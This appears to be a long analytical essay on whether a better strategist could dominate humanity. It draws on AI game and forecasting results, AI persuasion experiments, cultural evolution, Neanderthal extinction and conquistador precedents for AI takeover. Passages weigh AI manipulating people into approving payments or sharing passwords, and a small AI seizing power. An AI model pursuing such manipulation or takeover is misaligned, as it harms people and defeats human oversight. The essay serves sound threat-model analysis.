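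Computer games provide evidence that strategies can fail through human error. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) compares programs that beat humans at several games. OpenAI's agents for the battle game Dota 2 recognised attacks and countered them before human players could react, even with a 200-millisecond delay meant to match human reaction time. The AI players also took in the whole map at once and made few of the careless mistakes that even expert humans make. After playing against AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, the professional Grzegorz Komincz said he had realised how much his own play relied on forcing opponents into mistakes.

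In these games, the best humans made many avoidable errors, and AI exploited them through speed and attention. Scharre also reports that the StarCraft and Dota agents seemed to rely on their superiority in small fights, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning, roughly as Barak and Edelman would predict. The agents were also fragile, and OpenAI's researchers had to adjust the model by hand whenever the makers of Dota 2 added characters or changed the map. More general systems may cope better, but these results show that a very fast AI can still depend on familiar rules.

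### Which tasks have headroom

Grace sorts tasks by how much room there is above human performance. She sees little in three kinds of task:

- Humans already come close to a known best result, as in solving a Rubik's cube.
- Humans already get most of the value. Her example is the fork, which designers can still improve, but which is perhaps 95% as good as it can be.
- Better performance quickly becomes intractable, as with predicting a chaotic system. She doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than humans do.

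She expects more headroom in four others:

- The task is competitive, so doing better than the opponent always pays.
- Doing it twice as fast is twice as good, and thinking time sets the pace.
- Theory suggests that perfect play is far beyond anything we have seen.
- Humans use very inefficient methods. Grace says that when she thinks about macroeconomics she seems to use her intuitions about water.

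Some strategic tasks, such as working out how to supply an army, are calculations that humans do inefficiently, so a machine could plausibly do them much better. Others, such as predicting whether an ally's government will fall in four years, may be intractable. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room to improve on human performance in the areas that matter, but she calls it an open question.

Her point about competitive tasks weakens the argument from unpredictability. In a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only relative skill counts. A strategist who can see six months ahead doesn't need to see ten years ahead if the opponent can see only three months. But luck still limits how often the better strategist wins. If it decides half the wars, even a much more skilled side wins at most three out of four.

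Grace adds that when both sides of a zero-sum contest improve, the outcome can stay the same. She imagines trials turning out much as before when excellent virtual prosecutors face excellent virtual defence lawyers. Whether that happens depends on who gets the better tools, and Barak and Edelman expect an AI system's opponents to be humans with AI assistance.

### AI against the best human forecasters

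Forecasting has become a test of these ideas, because AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, Hindustan Times reports. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world.

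Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison with ten professional forecasters. In the latest results, reported in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that it could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in 2026.

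The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute cautions that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from them.

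Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams that discuss and update do better. The company has a commercial interest, but the objection is fair. Good Judgment also notes that a system that sees the market price can do well by copying it. The pseudonymous forum writer Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price they were given, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

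These results fit Barak and Edelman's picture in one respect. In Go, programs quickly went far beyond the best humans, while in forecasting, AI systems rose rapidly to the level of the best humans and have not yet clearly passed it. If that level is close to the limit of what anyone can know, the scores should stop improving. But the scores could equally be on their way past the human level, and we can't tell which from a few months of near-ties.

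Market prices may also be less accurate than they could be. Good Judgment says its forecasters were certain the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in September 2025, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s, though one correct forecast is weak evidence. According to Hindustan Times, an AI developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. His return was the sixth best in the market's history, so he is an extreme case and may have been lucky.

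The more serious gap in this evidence is that the Metaculus Cup has a horizon of four months, while Barak and Edelman's claim concerns years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

AI forecasters can get around the lack of practice by predicting past events. Developers can give a system a snapshot of the information available at some past date, ask it to predict what happened next, correct its method, then wipe its memory and repeat. Humans can't forget what they know, so they can't practise this way nearly as well. Such training gives AI a rough simulator for prediction, though not for strategy.

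A strategist needs to know what would happen after each possible choice, and AI has been weaker at this kind of forecasting. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in Forecasting Research Institute tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins an election. Even a good answer may not tell a strategist what to do, because a bad economy might cause both the election result and the crash.

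Alexander says the institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to study this. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. The experiment should show how much harder it is for AI to forecast the effects of actions than to forecast events, at least in a game with fixed rules.

### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman also doubted that greater intelligence would help much with social manipulation. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a child out of a toy, or a dog out of a bone, knows that being cleverer brings diminishing returns. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested something close to this with adults in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

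In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers subtracted the change in ratings that followed a chat about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, had paid time to research them and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

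| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Training did little to help the debaters. Forty-three of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could be chance. Go professionals improved after studying their AI opponents, so the debaters' gap looks like a different kind, and the reason may be the length and speed of the AI's replies. Without limits, the AI wrote replies of 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues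 limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and 12 with it, and across all groups the number of claims predicted how far people's views moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones. So the room to improve on human persuaders in this task lay in how much a persuader could say, and there was no sign that the AI chose better arguments than a champion debater would. Barak and Edelman were right that AI's main potential advantage was processing large amounts of information quickly, but they underestimated how much this would help in persuading people.

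The researchers tested effects on behaviour as well as opinion. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the opinion experiments and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When they gave the donors a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on how much people gave.

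An AI system that wanted lasting allies would therefore have to keep talking to them. The fading of the effect matters less if the AI needs someone for a single action, such as approving a payment or sharing a password, because the effect only has to last a few minutes. But people may guard a password more carefully than a £1 bonus, and they may be warier of a stranger's request outside a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test requests where people had much to lose.

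## How humans came to dominate other species

If strategy did not make humans dominant, the best candidate explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and practices that each generation inherits, improves and passes on. If humans won because they inherited more culture than any other animal, an AI system that only planned better than humans would lack the main advantage that made them dominant.

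Grace illustrates this by imagining Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power took a great deal of intelligence to create, but very little of it was his own. His society also coordinates far better. Alice might see an occasional trading meeting between several tribes, while Bob has banks and the internet.

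Grace also compares people who share the same inheritance. She says geniuses today live much like people of average intelligence, because being twice as clever doesn't give anyone technology that is twice as good. It only lets them buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy. This comparison is weaker than the one between Alice and Bob, since living standards are a poor measure of power and most geniuses aren't trying to dominate anyone.

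### Skills that nobody could work out alone

The philosopher Levy (2016) argues in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* that most people hold a mistaken "Martian model" of human success, named after *The Martian*, a film in which a stranded astronaut survives by reasoning his way through one problem after another. Levy looks at what happened to real explorers in harsh places.

In 1846 two British ships got stuck in sea ice at King William Island in the Arctic. The Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources, the ships were well supplied, and their commander, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic voyage. Every member of the expedition died. About half a century later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island and survived because the Netsilik taught him many of the skills he needed.

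Franklin's men might have starved even with Inuit skills, because there were 129 of them on an island that supported small groups of hunters, while Amundsen had a crew of six. But it is hard to see how one clever person could have invented those skills. The Inuit stretched, scraped, moistened and restretched caribou skins, then sewed them into parkas that kept heat in and let moisture out. They wore three layers of stockings, each with a different design, under two kinds of boots. Their snow houses stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, while the walls stayed near freezing and didn't melt.

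In Levy's other case, from Australia in 1861, Aboriginal people gave members of the Burke and Wills expedition cakes made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. The explorers didn't want to depend on people they considered inferior, so they gathered and ground the seeds themselves. The local people roasted the seed cases before grinding them, but the explorers did not. Their version satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

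Levy thinks it takes surprisingly little intelligence to build up such techniques. Someone makes a slightly different bow, perhaps by accident, others see that it shoots better, and they copy it. People often can't explain why a technique works, so it is safest to copy all of it, including steps that look pointless. Children seem inclined to do this. In a 1993 experiment that Levy describes, an adult used a rake with its tines down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees who had watched this flipped the rake over and used the flat side, which worked much better. Children tended to copy the inefficient method, but their habit would have been safer with nardoo.

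### How copying, numbers and time work together

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned this process into a formula in a 2004 paper. It works as follows:

1. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group.
2. Copying is hard, so the typical learner falls short of that person by some amount, α.
3. Learners vary through luck or insight. The size of this variation is β, and a few learners may end up better than the person they copied.
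4. The next generation copies the new best person.

If N is the number of learners, the formula gives:

expected change in the best person's skill per generation = −α + β × (ln N + 0.577)

The logarithm of N appears because a larger group makes more attempts, so its best attempt is likely to be better. The 0.577 comes from the bell-like distribution Henrich chose for the learners' results. When the right-hand side is negative, the skill decays over the generations. A skill whose typical shortfall is 5 times the variation needs about 80 learners to persist. At 7 times the variation it needs about 620, and at 9 times about 4,550.

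Improvements add up over generations. In a group of 10,000, the best person's level in the hardest of these skills rises by about 0.79β per generation, or 79β over 100 generations, without anyone becoming cleverer. The group would need more than 10^37 people to make the same gain in one generation. Real skills become harder to copy as they grow more complex, so the improvement eventually stops, but larger groups should be able to sustain harder skills.

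*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) describes laboratory versions of this process. Researchers taught people to tie rock-climbing knots or to copy a complicated picture with image-editing software, and each "generation" of participants learned from the one before. Groups were the same size, but learners in some groups could study more teachers, and they combined what the best performers did well. By the final generation, the worst participant with many teachers was better than the best participant with few. Both kinds of group contained naturally gifted people, but only the gifted people with many teachers improved on the previous generation's best work.

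Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that more contact isn't always better, because a group in which everyone copies everyone can settle too early on a mediocre solution. For example, about a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but they largely disappeared for a century after Henry Ford's cheaper Model T arrived in 1908.

Henrich's original example was Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. Over the following millennia the Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and catching fish, and by the time Europeans arrived their toolkit was far simpler than the mainland's. Henrich argued that the island had too few people to maintain its hardest skills.

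Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists rejected this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that models like Henrich's link group size to technology only under implausible conditions, such as learners copying the most skilled person in the whole group. If children learn from their own parents instead, the average change per generation in Henrich's formula becomes −α + 0.577β, which doesn't depend on the number of people. Vaesen and colleagues also argued that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological record and with observations of living hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians may also have given up some tools because they no longer needed them.

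Henrich and others replied that the population that matters is all the people who exchange ideas with one another, which may be much larger than the local group. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody knows how many people exchanged ideas 40,000 years ago.

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found some support for Henrich when they compared fishing and other marine tools in ten island societies in Oceania. Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds. But the pattern was uneven, since the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 kinds, fewer than Tikopia had with only 1,500 people.

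The higher-bar reading doesn't depend on whether population size had much effect on technology, because copying and time could have produced that technology anyway. The Inuit were few but had some of the most elaborate tools of any hunter-gatherers. Their case counts against a simple rule that more people make better tools, but it supports Levy's claim that accumulated knowledge made humans successful.

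### Toddlers and apes

Copying others requires specific mental abilities. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether these abilities set humans apart from other apes more than general intelligence does. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities and reaching a reward with a stick. The social tasks included learning a solution by watching someone, following a person's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

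| Group | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33–36% |

The children clearly led the chimpanzees only on the social tasks. The chimpanzees were better at using the stick and at adding quantities together. If humans were more intelligent in every way, the children should have led on both kinds of task.

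The social tasks may have favoured the children, because a human ran all the tests and apes may be better at reading other apes. The children had also been using language for about a year. Toddlers still have years of brain development ahead of them, so their scores can't show that adults reason about the physical world no better than chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues think that children's early social skills let them absorb what their group knows, and that most of the adult advantage grows from this.

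The result doesn't neatly separate learning from strategy either. A child who can tell what someone is trying to do learns faster from teachers and is better placed to outwit a rival, so the same ability may have given humans both advantages.

### Chimpanzees at competitive games

Martin, Bhui and colleagues came closer to testing strategic skill directly in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014). Two chimpanzees sat at touch screens, and each pressed Left or Right. The matcher won food if both pressed the same side, and the mismatcher won if they pressed different sides. At the start, neither knew what its opponent could win.

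The researchers compared the choices with the Nash equilibrium, a pattern of play in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choices. Suppose a match on Left gives the matcher three times the reward of a match on Right. If the mismatcher pressed each side half the time, the matcher would do best to press Left every time, and the mismatcher could then win every round by pressing Right. In equilibrium, Left and Right must give the matcher the same average reward, so the mismatcher presses Right 75% of the time (3 × 25% = 1 × 75%). Changing the matcher's rewards should therefore change the mismatcher's behaviour, which most people find counterintuitive.

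Across three games with different rewards, the theory predicts that mismatchers will press Right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time. The chimpanzees did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. Two groups of humans played the third game, and their choices were about 13 percentage points from equilibrium on average, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. The gap remained when the researchers counted only the chimpanzees' first 400 rounds, as many as the humans played. Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees compete constantly for rank and stay good at it, while humans lost some of this ability as their brains made room for language.

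The samples were small. Caltech, where some of the researchers worked, reported six chimpanzees and 16 Japanese students. The other human group came from Bossou, in Guinea. The evidence that the chimpanzees adjusted faster to their opponents also excludes a quarter of their sessions, in which they heavily favoured one side of the screen.

A bigger problem with treating these results as evidence of strategic thinking is that pigeons reach equilibrium too. In *Like chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), pigeons (Columba livia domestica) match and Nash equilibrate*, Hachiga, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) found this by putting pairs of pigeons through the same games. A simple computer model that repeats choices in proportion to how often they have been rewarded also reached equilibrium. An animal can apparently do so in these games by repeating choices that have produced food, without thinking about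 its opponent.

Equilibrium play also doesn't guarantee winning. A player who notices an opponent's bad habits can often do better by exploiting them than by sticking to equilibrium, and no chimpanzee played against a human. In Nagel's guessing game, players who chose the equilibrium number would have lost to ordinary students.

The experiment shows that humans can dominate chimpanzees without being better than them at quick, repeated contests of this kind, which modestly supports the higher-bar reading. But as Martin and colleagues acknowledge, the games involved no long plans or alliances, and the players couldn't talk. The researchers expect humans to outperform other species in games that require cooperation. Human strategic skill may lie mostly in abilities the experiment didn't test, such as organising ten hunters to drive a herd towards a cliff.

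### The Neanderthals

Comparisons with apes don't separate the effects of cumulative culture and brainpower very well, because humans have far more of both. Neanderthals are a better test because they had brains about as large as ours and made complex tools. They had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years before modern humans arrived, and they disappeared around 40,000 years ago. If modern humans replaced them by being cleverer, that would be the closest historical match to the lower-bar reading.

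In 2011 the archaeologists Paul Mellars and Jennifer French argued that numbers were decisive in modern humans' replacement of Neanderthals. They studied south-western France, which has the densest concentration of sites from the period. According to *Modern humans 10 Neandertals 1* (2011), archaeologists had found 26 and 37 sites respectively from the last two toolmaking traditions that Mellars and French attributed to Neanderthals, and 147 from early modern humans. The modern human sites were also twice as large on average, with nearly twice as many stone tools and animal bones per square metre. Mellars and French treated the three measures as independent, multiplied them, and concluded that modern humans had arrived in at least ten times the Neanderthals' numbers.

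The estimate multiplies its measures together, so an error in any one of them distorts the result. A population that moved camp twice as often would leave twice as many sites without having any more people. João Zilhão of the University of Barcelona told the Associated Press that the study's methods were outdated and that modern humans had absorbed the Neanderthals rather than replacing them. Most people alive today do carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

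Mellars didn't think numbers were the whole explanation. In the University of Cambridge announcement of the study, he credited new technology and behaviour with allowing modern humans to survive in such large populations. According to the announcement, these included long-range hunting spears, probably better methods of storing food, and contacts between groups that could trade when food ran short. On this account, culture gave modern humans the numbers to beat the Neanderthals. Researchers still dispute whether better brains produced that culture.

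*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) showed that the Neanderthals could have disappeared even if modern humans had no advantage. In its simulation, Europe has room for a fixed number of bands. At each step a random band dies out and a copy of another random band replaces it, regardless of species. Occasionally a band of modern humans also arrives from Africa. The Neanderthals always disappear eventually, because modern humans can return from Africa if they die out in Europe, but no Neanderthals arrive from elsewhere.

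If Europe has room for 100 bands, each modern human band that establishes itself has a 1% chance that its descendants will eventually fill the continent. With 100 such arrivals, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The simulated replacement can also take as long as the real one. Assuming 12,000 years of overlap and 100 bands of 50 people, Kolodny and Feldman would reject their model only if a territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years.

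Their model is a null hypothesis, an explanation without special causes that other explanations have to beat. It shows that the Neanderthals' disappearance alone isn't evidence that modern humans were superior, but it doesn't rule out that they were. According to *Living on the edge* (2019), the most commonly accepted explanation was still competition, in which Homo sapiens had better technical skills, greater cognitive abilities, wider social networks and a more varied diet, though some prehistorians disputed this. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) surveyed 216 specialists. Most saw demography as the main cause, but they were divided over the role of competition with modern humans.

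Recent work mostly adds to the case that Neanderthals were vulnerable before they met serious competition. Two studies make climate alone an unlikely cause:

- According to *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024), the area with a suitable climate had been about as small roughly 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals survived both times. The arrival of Homo sapiens may have made the difference.
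- In *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025), suitable territory stayed stable or grew while the population shrank. One proposed explanation is that Neanderthal groups had become cut off from each other.

*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) suggests that late Neanderthals across Europe largely descended from a single expansion that began in south-western France about 65,000 years ago, which left them genetically very similar. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* (2019) found that inbreeding, bad luck and the difficulties of living in very small groups, such as finding a mate, might have been enough to drive the Neanderthals extinct even without a competitor.

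Modern humans may also have absorbed the Neanderthals gradually. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) models small groups of modern humans repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities and having children with them, until little distinctively Neanderthal ancestry remains. Much of this result follows from the model's assumption that the modern human population is effectively infinite.

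The population figures behind all these accounts are very uncertain. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) gives estimates for Neanderthals in Iberia that range from 250 to 7,500. Several models can explain the Neanderthals' disappearance without any difference in intelligence. They don't make such a difference unlikely, but they undermine the inference that modern humans were cleverer because they survived, and the lower-bar reading depends on that inference. There is also no sign that anyone planned the replacement. Bands moved, had children and competed for the same reindeer for thousands of years, probably without knowing that one kind of human was disappearing.

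### Were brains still the limit?

Bostrom's 2009 essay on the website Edge works as a reply to much of this. He argues that culture and institutions can't be rivals to brainpower as explanations, because every invention and theory had to pass through somebody's mind. He also defines intelligence broadly, including social intuition and wisdom, and counts peer review, better communication tools and even a larger population as ways to improve humanity's collective intelligence. Much of what Henrich credits to culture is therefore a form of intelligence for Bostrom.

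Human progress clearly requires brains, and brainpower could also limit its pace even if better brains aren't what sped it up. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that human skulls probably stopped expanding at least 200,000 years ago, and Levy notes that human achievements have grown enormously over the last 50,000 years while intelligence probably hasn't. Better brains therefore can't explain why progress sped up, but smarter humans might still have progressed faster throughout. Similarly, a factory can increase its output a hundredfold by hiring more workers, but faster workers would still have produced more at every stage.

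Henrich's formula gives Bostrom some support, because it depends directly on the typical shortfall in copying but only on the logarithm of the number of learners. If people became 20% better at copying the hardest skill in the earlier example, the shortfall would fall from 9 to 7.2 times the variation, and the number of learners needed to preserve the skill would fall from about 4,550 to about 750. In this model, a modest improvement in brains does as much to preserve the skill as a sixfold increase in population. The figures are invented, and the result depends on everyone copying the best person, which is the assumption that Vaesen and colleagues attacked. Even so, someone who accepts Henrich's account can't conclude that better brains would have made little difference.

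### What each explanation implies for AI

That example shows an improvement in learning, which is different from strategic skill. A child who faithfully copies an inefficient way of using a rake is a good learner but a poor strategist. Cooperation is a separate ability too, since people can work together well under a mediocre plan or one that nobody made.

If humans became dominant because they could learn from others, better strategy alone would add little, which is the higher-bar reading. But an AI system that learned better than humans could gain on them even without being a better strategist. If cooperation made humans dominant, the ability of one system matters less than whether many systems can work together or persuade people to work with them. A highly intelligent but isolated system would be in Alice's position. Human history suggests that a better strategist with no other advantage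 would have a good chance of dominating only if strategic skill was the main cause of human dominance.

The evidence favours learning and cooperation as explanations for human dominance, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from strategy. Hunters who planned ambushes had more food, and better-fed groups could grow, teach more children and preserve more skills. No experiment has measured how much better humans are than other animals at planning over months or years, so it is unknown how much strategic skill contributed. Because small advantages in growth compound over centuries, strategy could have mattered a lot overall even if its effect was too small to see in any single contest.

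Levy agrees that his account doesn't make AI harmless. He sees no obstacle in principle to AI systems acquiring culture, and he thinks they might then accumulate knowledge faster than humans. He is still optimistic because he thinks groups reason better when their members disagree. People are better at finding faults in other people's theories than in their own, so a community with varied views explores more possibilities. AI systems would therefore have a reason to keep humans around as a source of different ideas.

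Levy's reassurance about AI is the weakest part of his argument, and it could be wrong even if his account of why humans succeeded is right. He admits that AI systems might simulate the diversity they need, or outpace humans despite sharing their discoveries. Even if they did value human ideas, they could keep a few million people thinking and writing without leaving them in charge of anything.

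## Small forces that conquered empires

Wars between humans test the lower-bar reading better than the fate of the Neanderthals does, because both sides can plan, bargain and learn from defeat. The strongest case for that reading comes from the early sixteenth century, when small groups of Spaniards and Portuguese took over lands with millions of inhabitants. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) concluded that it is more plausible than people sometimes think that a small AI system could take over the world.

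In a later review of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo called the conquistadors his favourite counterexample to what he considered a flawed model of conquest. He was answering the argument that an AI system would need to be far more capable than the most powerful human to take over the world, because China is far more capable than any single person and still can't do it.

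### Three campaigns

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, without permission from his superiors. The Aztec empire ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, a city on a lake island. Cortés fought some of the peoples he met along the way and allied with others, and the emperor, Moctezuma, received him in the capital. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés left some of his men in the city, beat Narváez in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army.

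While Cortés was away, the Spaniards in the capital massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards escaped with heavy losses, and Moctezuma died. Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and gathered allies for months. He began the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The city fell in August.

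Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. An epidemic had apparently killed its ruler, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to a meeting, where Pizarro ambushed him, slaughtered his attendants and took him hostage. Pizarro gave orders through him for months, then killed him. He then allied with some Inca generals and ruled through puppets. One puppet, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spaniards did not fully control the region until 1572.

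Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan the capture of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers plus local allies, and some of his enemies had more cannons.

Kokotajlo thinks these conquests were due partly to technology and partly to strategic and diplomatic cunning, because he doubts that 500 local warriors, trained and armed by Cortés and then left to themselves, would have taken over Mexico. He describes both advantages as "better but not that much better". He attributes the cunning to experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. An AI system would have no experience of taking over a world, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same benefit.

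However, his thought experiment changes more than cunning. The 500 warriors would also have lacked the ships that kept bringing Spaniards to Mexico. Their neighbours might have refused to follow a people they had fought for generations, and may have found it easier to join an outsider with no local feuds.

### Whose army it was

Kokotajlo writes that Cortés landed with about one soldier for every thousand of Tenochtitlan's, but his own figures for the Aztec army give a ratio between one in 160 and one in 600. Those figures are also rough. He says the city had over 200,000 people, while some historians now put the population nearer 50,000 or 60,000, so most of an army of 300,000 would have had to come from elsewhere.

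By the final assault the odds had changed greatly. By Kokotajlo's numbers, Cortés's side had between about a quarter and two and a half times as many fighters as the defenders. Spaniards made up about 1% of his force, and most of them had not landed with him, since he started with 500, lost many of them and finished with 1,000. Kokotajlo is right that the Spanish crown never committed more than a small fraction of its strength, but Cortés needed Spanish ships to keep arriving.

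The allies had their own political goals. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books that ask why many different groups joined forces, rather than how a few Spaniards beat an empire. In one of them, Stefan Rinke presents the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples, in which the Tlaxcalans and others used the Spaniards for their own ends. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), had already denied that small numbers of Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. A Publishers Weekly review of the book summarises his view of the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". In an afterword to the 2021 edition, Restall criticises even his own phrase "native allies", because local leaders often started the alliances.

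If the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés, then tens of thousands of experienced warriors beat the Aztecs with the help of a small foreign contingent, which is much less surprising than 500 men beating an empire. But this doesn't explain why Spain ended up ruling Mexico after the war, while the Tlaxcalans kept only a favoured status.

Kokotajlo asks why no ambitious local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other and won. He answers that cunning mattered little compared with other things, which is a large concession in an essay that offers cunning as the missing factor.

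### How cunning were they?

Much of what we know about Cortés's cunning comes from his own long letters to the king. He wrote them to justify an illegal expedition, and he had good reason to present luck and his allies' decisions as part of his plan. Dyck complains that many histories of the conquest rework those letters with little criticism.

Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) showed how this kind of evidence can mislead. The story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, which Kokotajlo also rejects, appears only in texts written decades later. In Townsend's account, Moctezuma collected intelligence carefully and had good reasons to let the Spaniards in, because a costly battle in sight of his capital would have made him look weak to his subject cities. She also thinks the Spanish advantage in technology was large. She and Restall both doubt Cortés's claim that he took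 Moctezuma hostage soon after arriving. Townsend puts the arrest months later, when Narváez's fleet appeared. If she is right, Cortés spent most of that winter as a guest in the city rather than secretly ruling it.

Cortés also made serious mistakes. According to HistoryNet, he thought he had beaten a professional Maya army when most of its soldiers were conscripted commoners, underestimated the Aztecs because their emperor had ordered them not to fight, and overestimated his Totonac allies. His first clash with the Tlaxcalans, who had good soldiers, shocked him.

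Kokotajlo wrote the essay from Wikipedia articles, then tested his claim by publishing forecasts of what he would find in a 1,400-page history and scoring them. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors* (2020), he gave a 65% chance that he would conclude the Aztecs had a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning. He later marked this "unclear", and was surprised by how good Aztec intelligence-gathering had been from the start.

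His forecasts about knowledge were more accurate. The Aztecs knew nothing about fighting at night, underrated cannons and boats until they saw them in action, and never quite learned to stop cavalry with pikes. Pizarro had talked to Cortés beforehand, but the Incas had not heard what happened to the Aztecs, so they let Pizarro through all their defences, walked unarmed into his ambush and then obeyed their captive emperor.

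Experience is the better-supported advantage. Someone who has seen several first contacts will handle the next one better without being any cleverer, and Spaniards passed these lessons to each other much as the Inuit passed on how to sew a parka. This experience counts as strategic skill in the sense that it helped them choose better actions, but they did not get it by out-thinking anyone. Kokotajlo suggests that intelligence could replace experience. This is possible, but the conquests provide no evidence for it, because nobody in them won by intelligence without experience.

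Kokotajlo's source for these checks is also a problem. From his description, it was William Prescott, whose nineteenth-century account of a few brave Spaniards belongs to the tradition named in Dyck's title. One reader told Kokotajlo that such a book was a poor guide and recommended Restall. He replied that the recent books seemed even more like arguments for a lesson. He had a point, but a history in the conquistadors' own tradition can't provide much independent evidence of how clever they were.

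### Disease and the caveat

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. He added a caveat that small forces can conquer large regions "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three long history books, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims had been correct. He repeated this in his later review.

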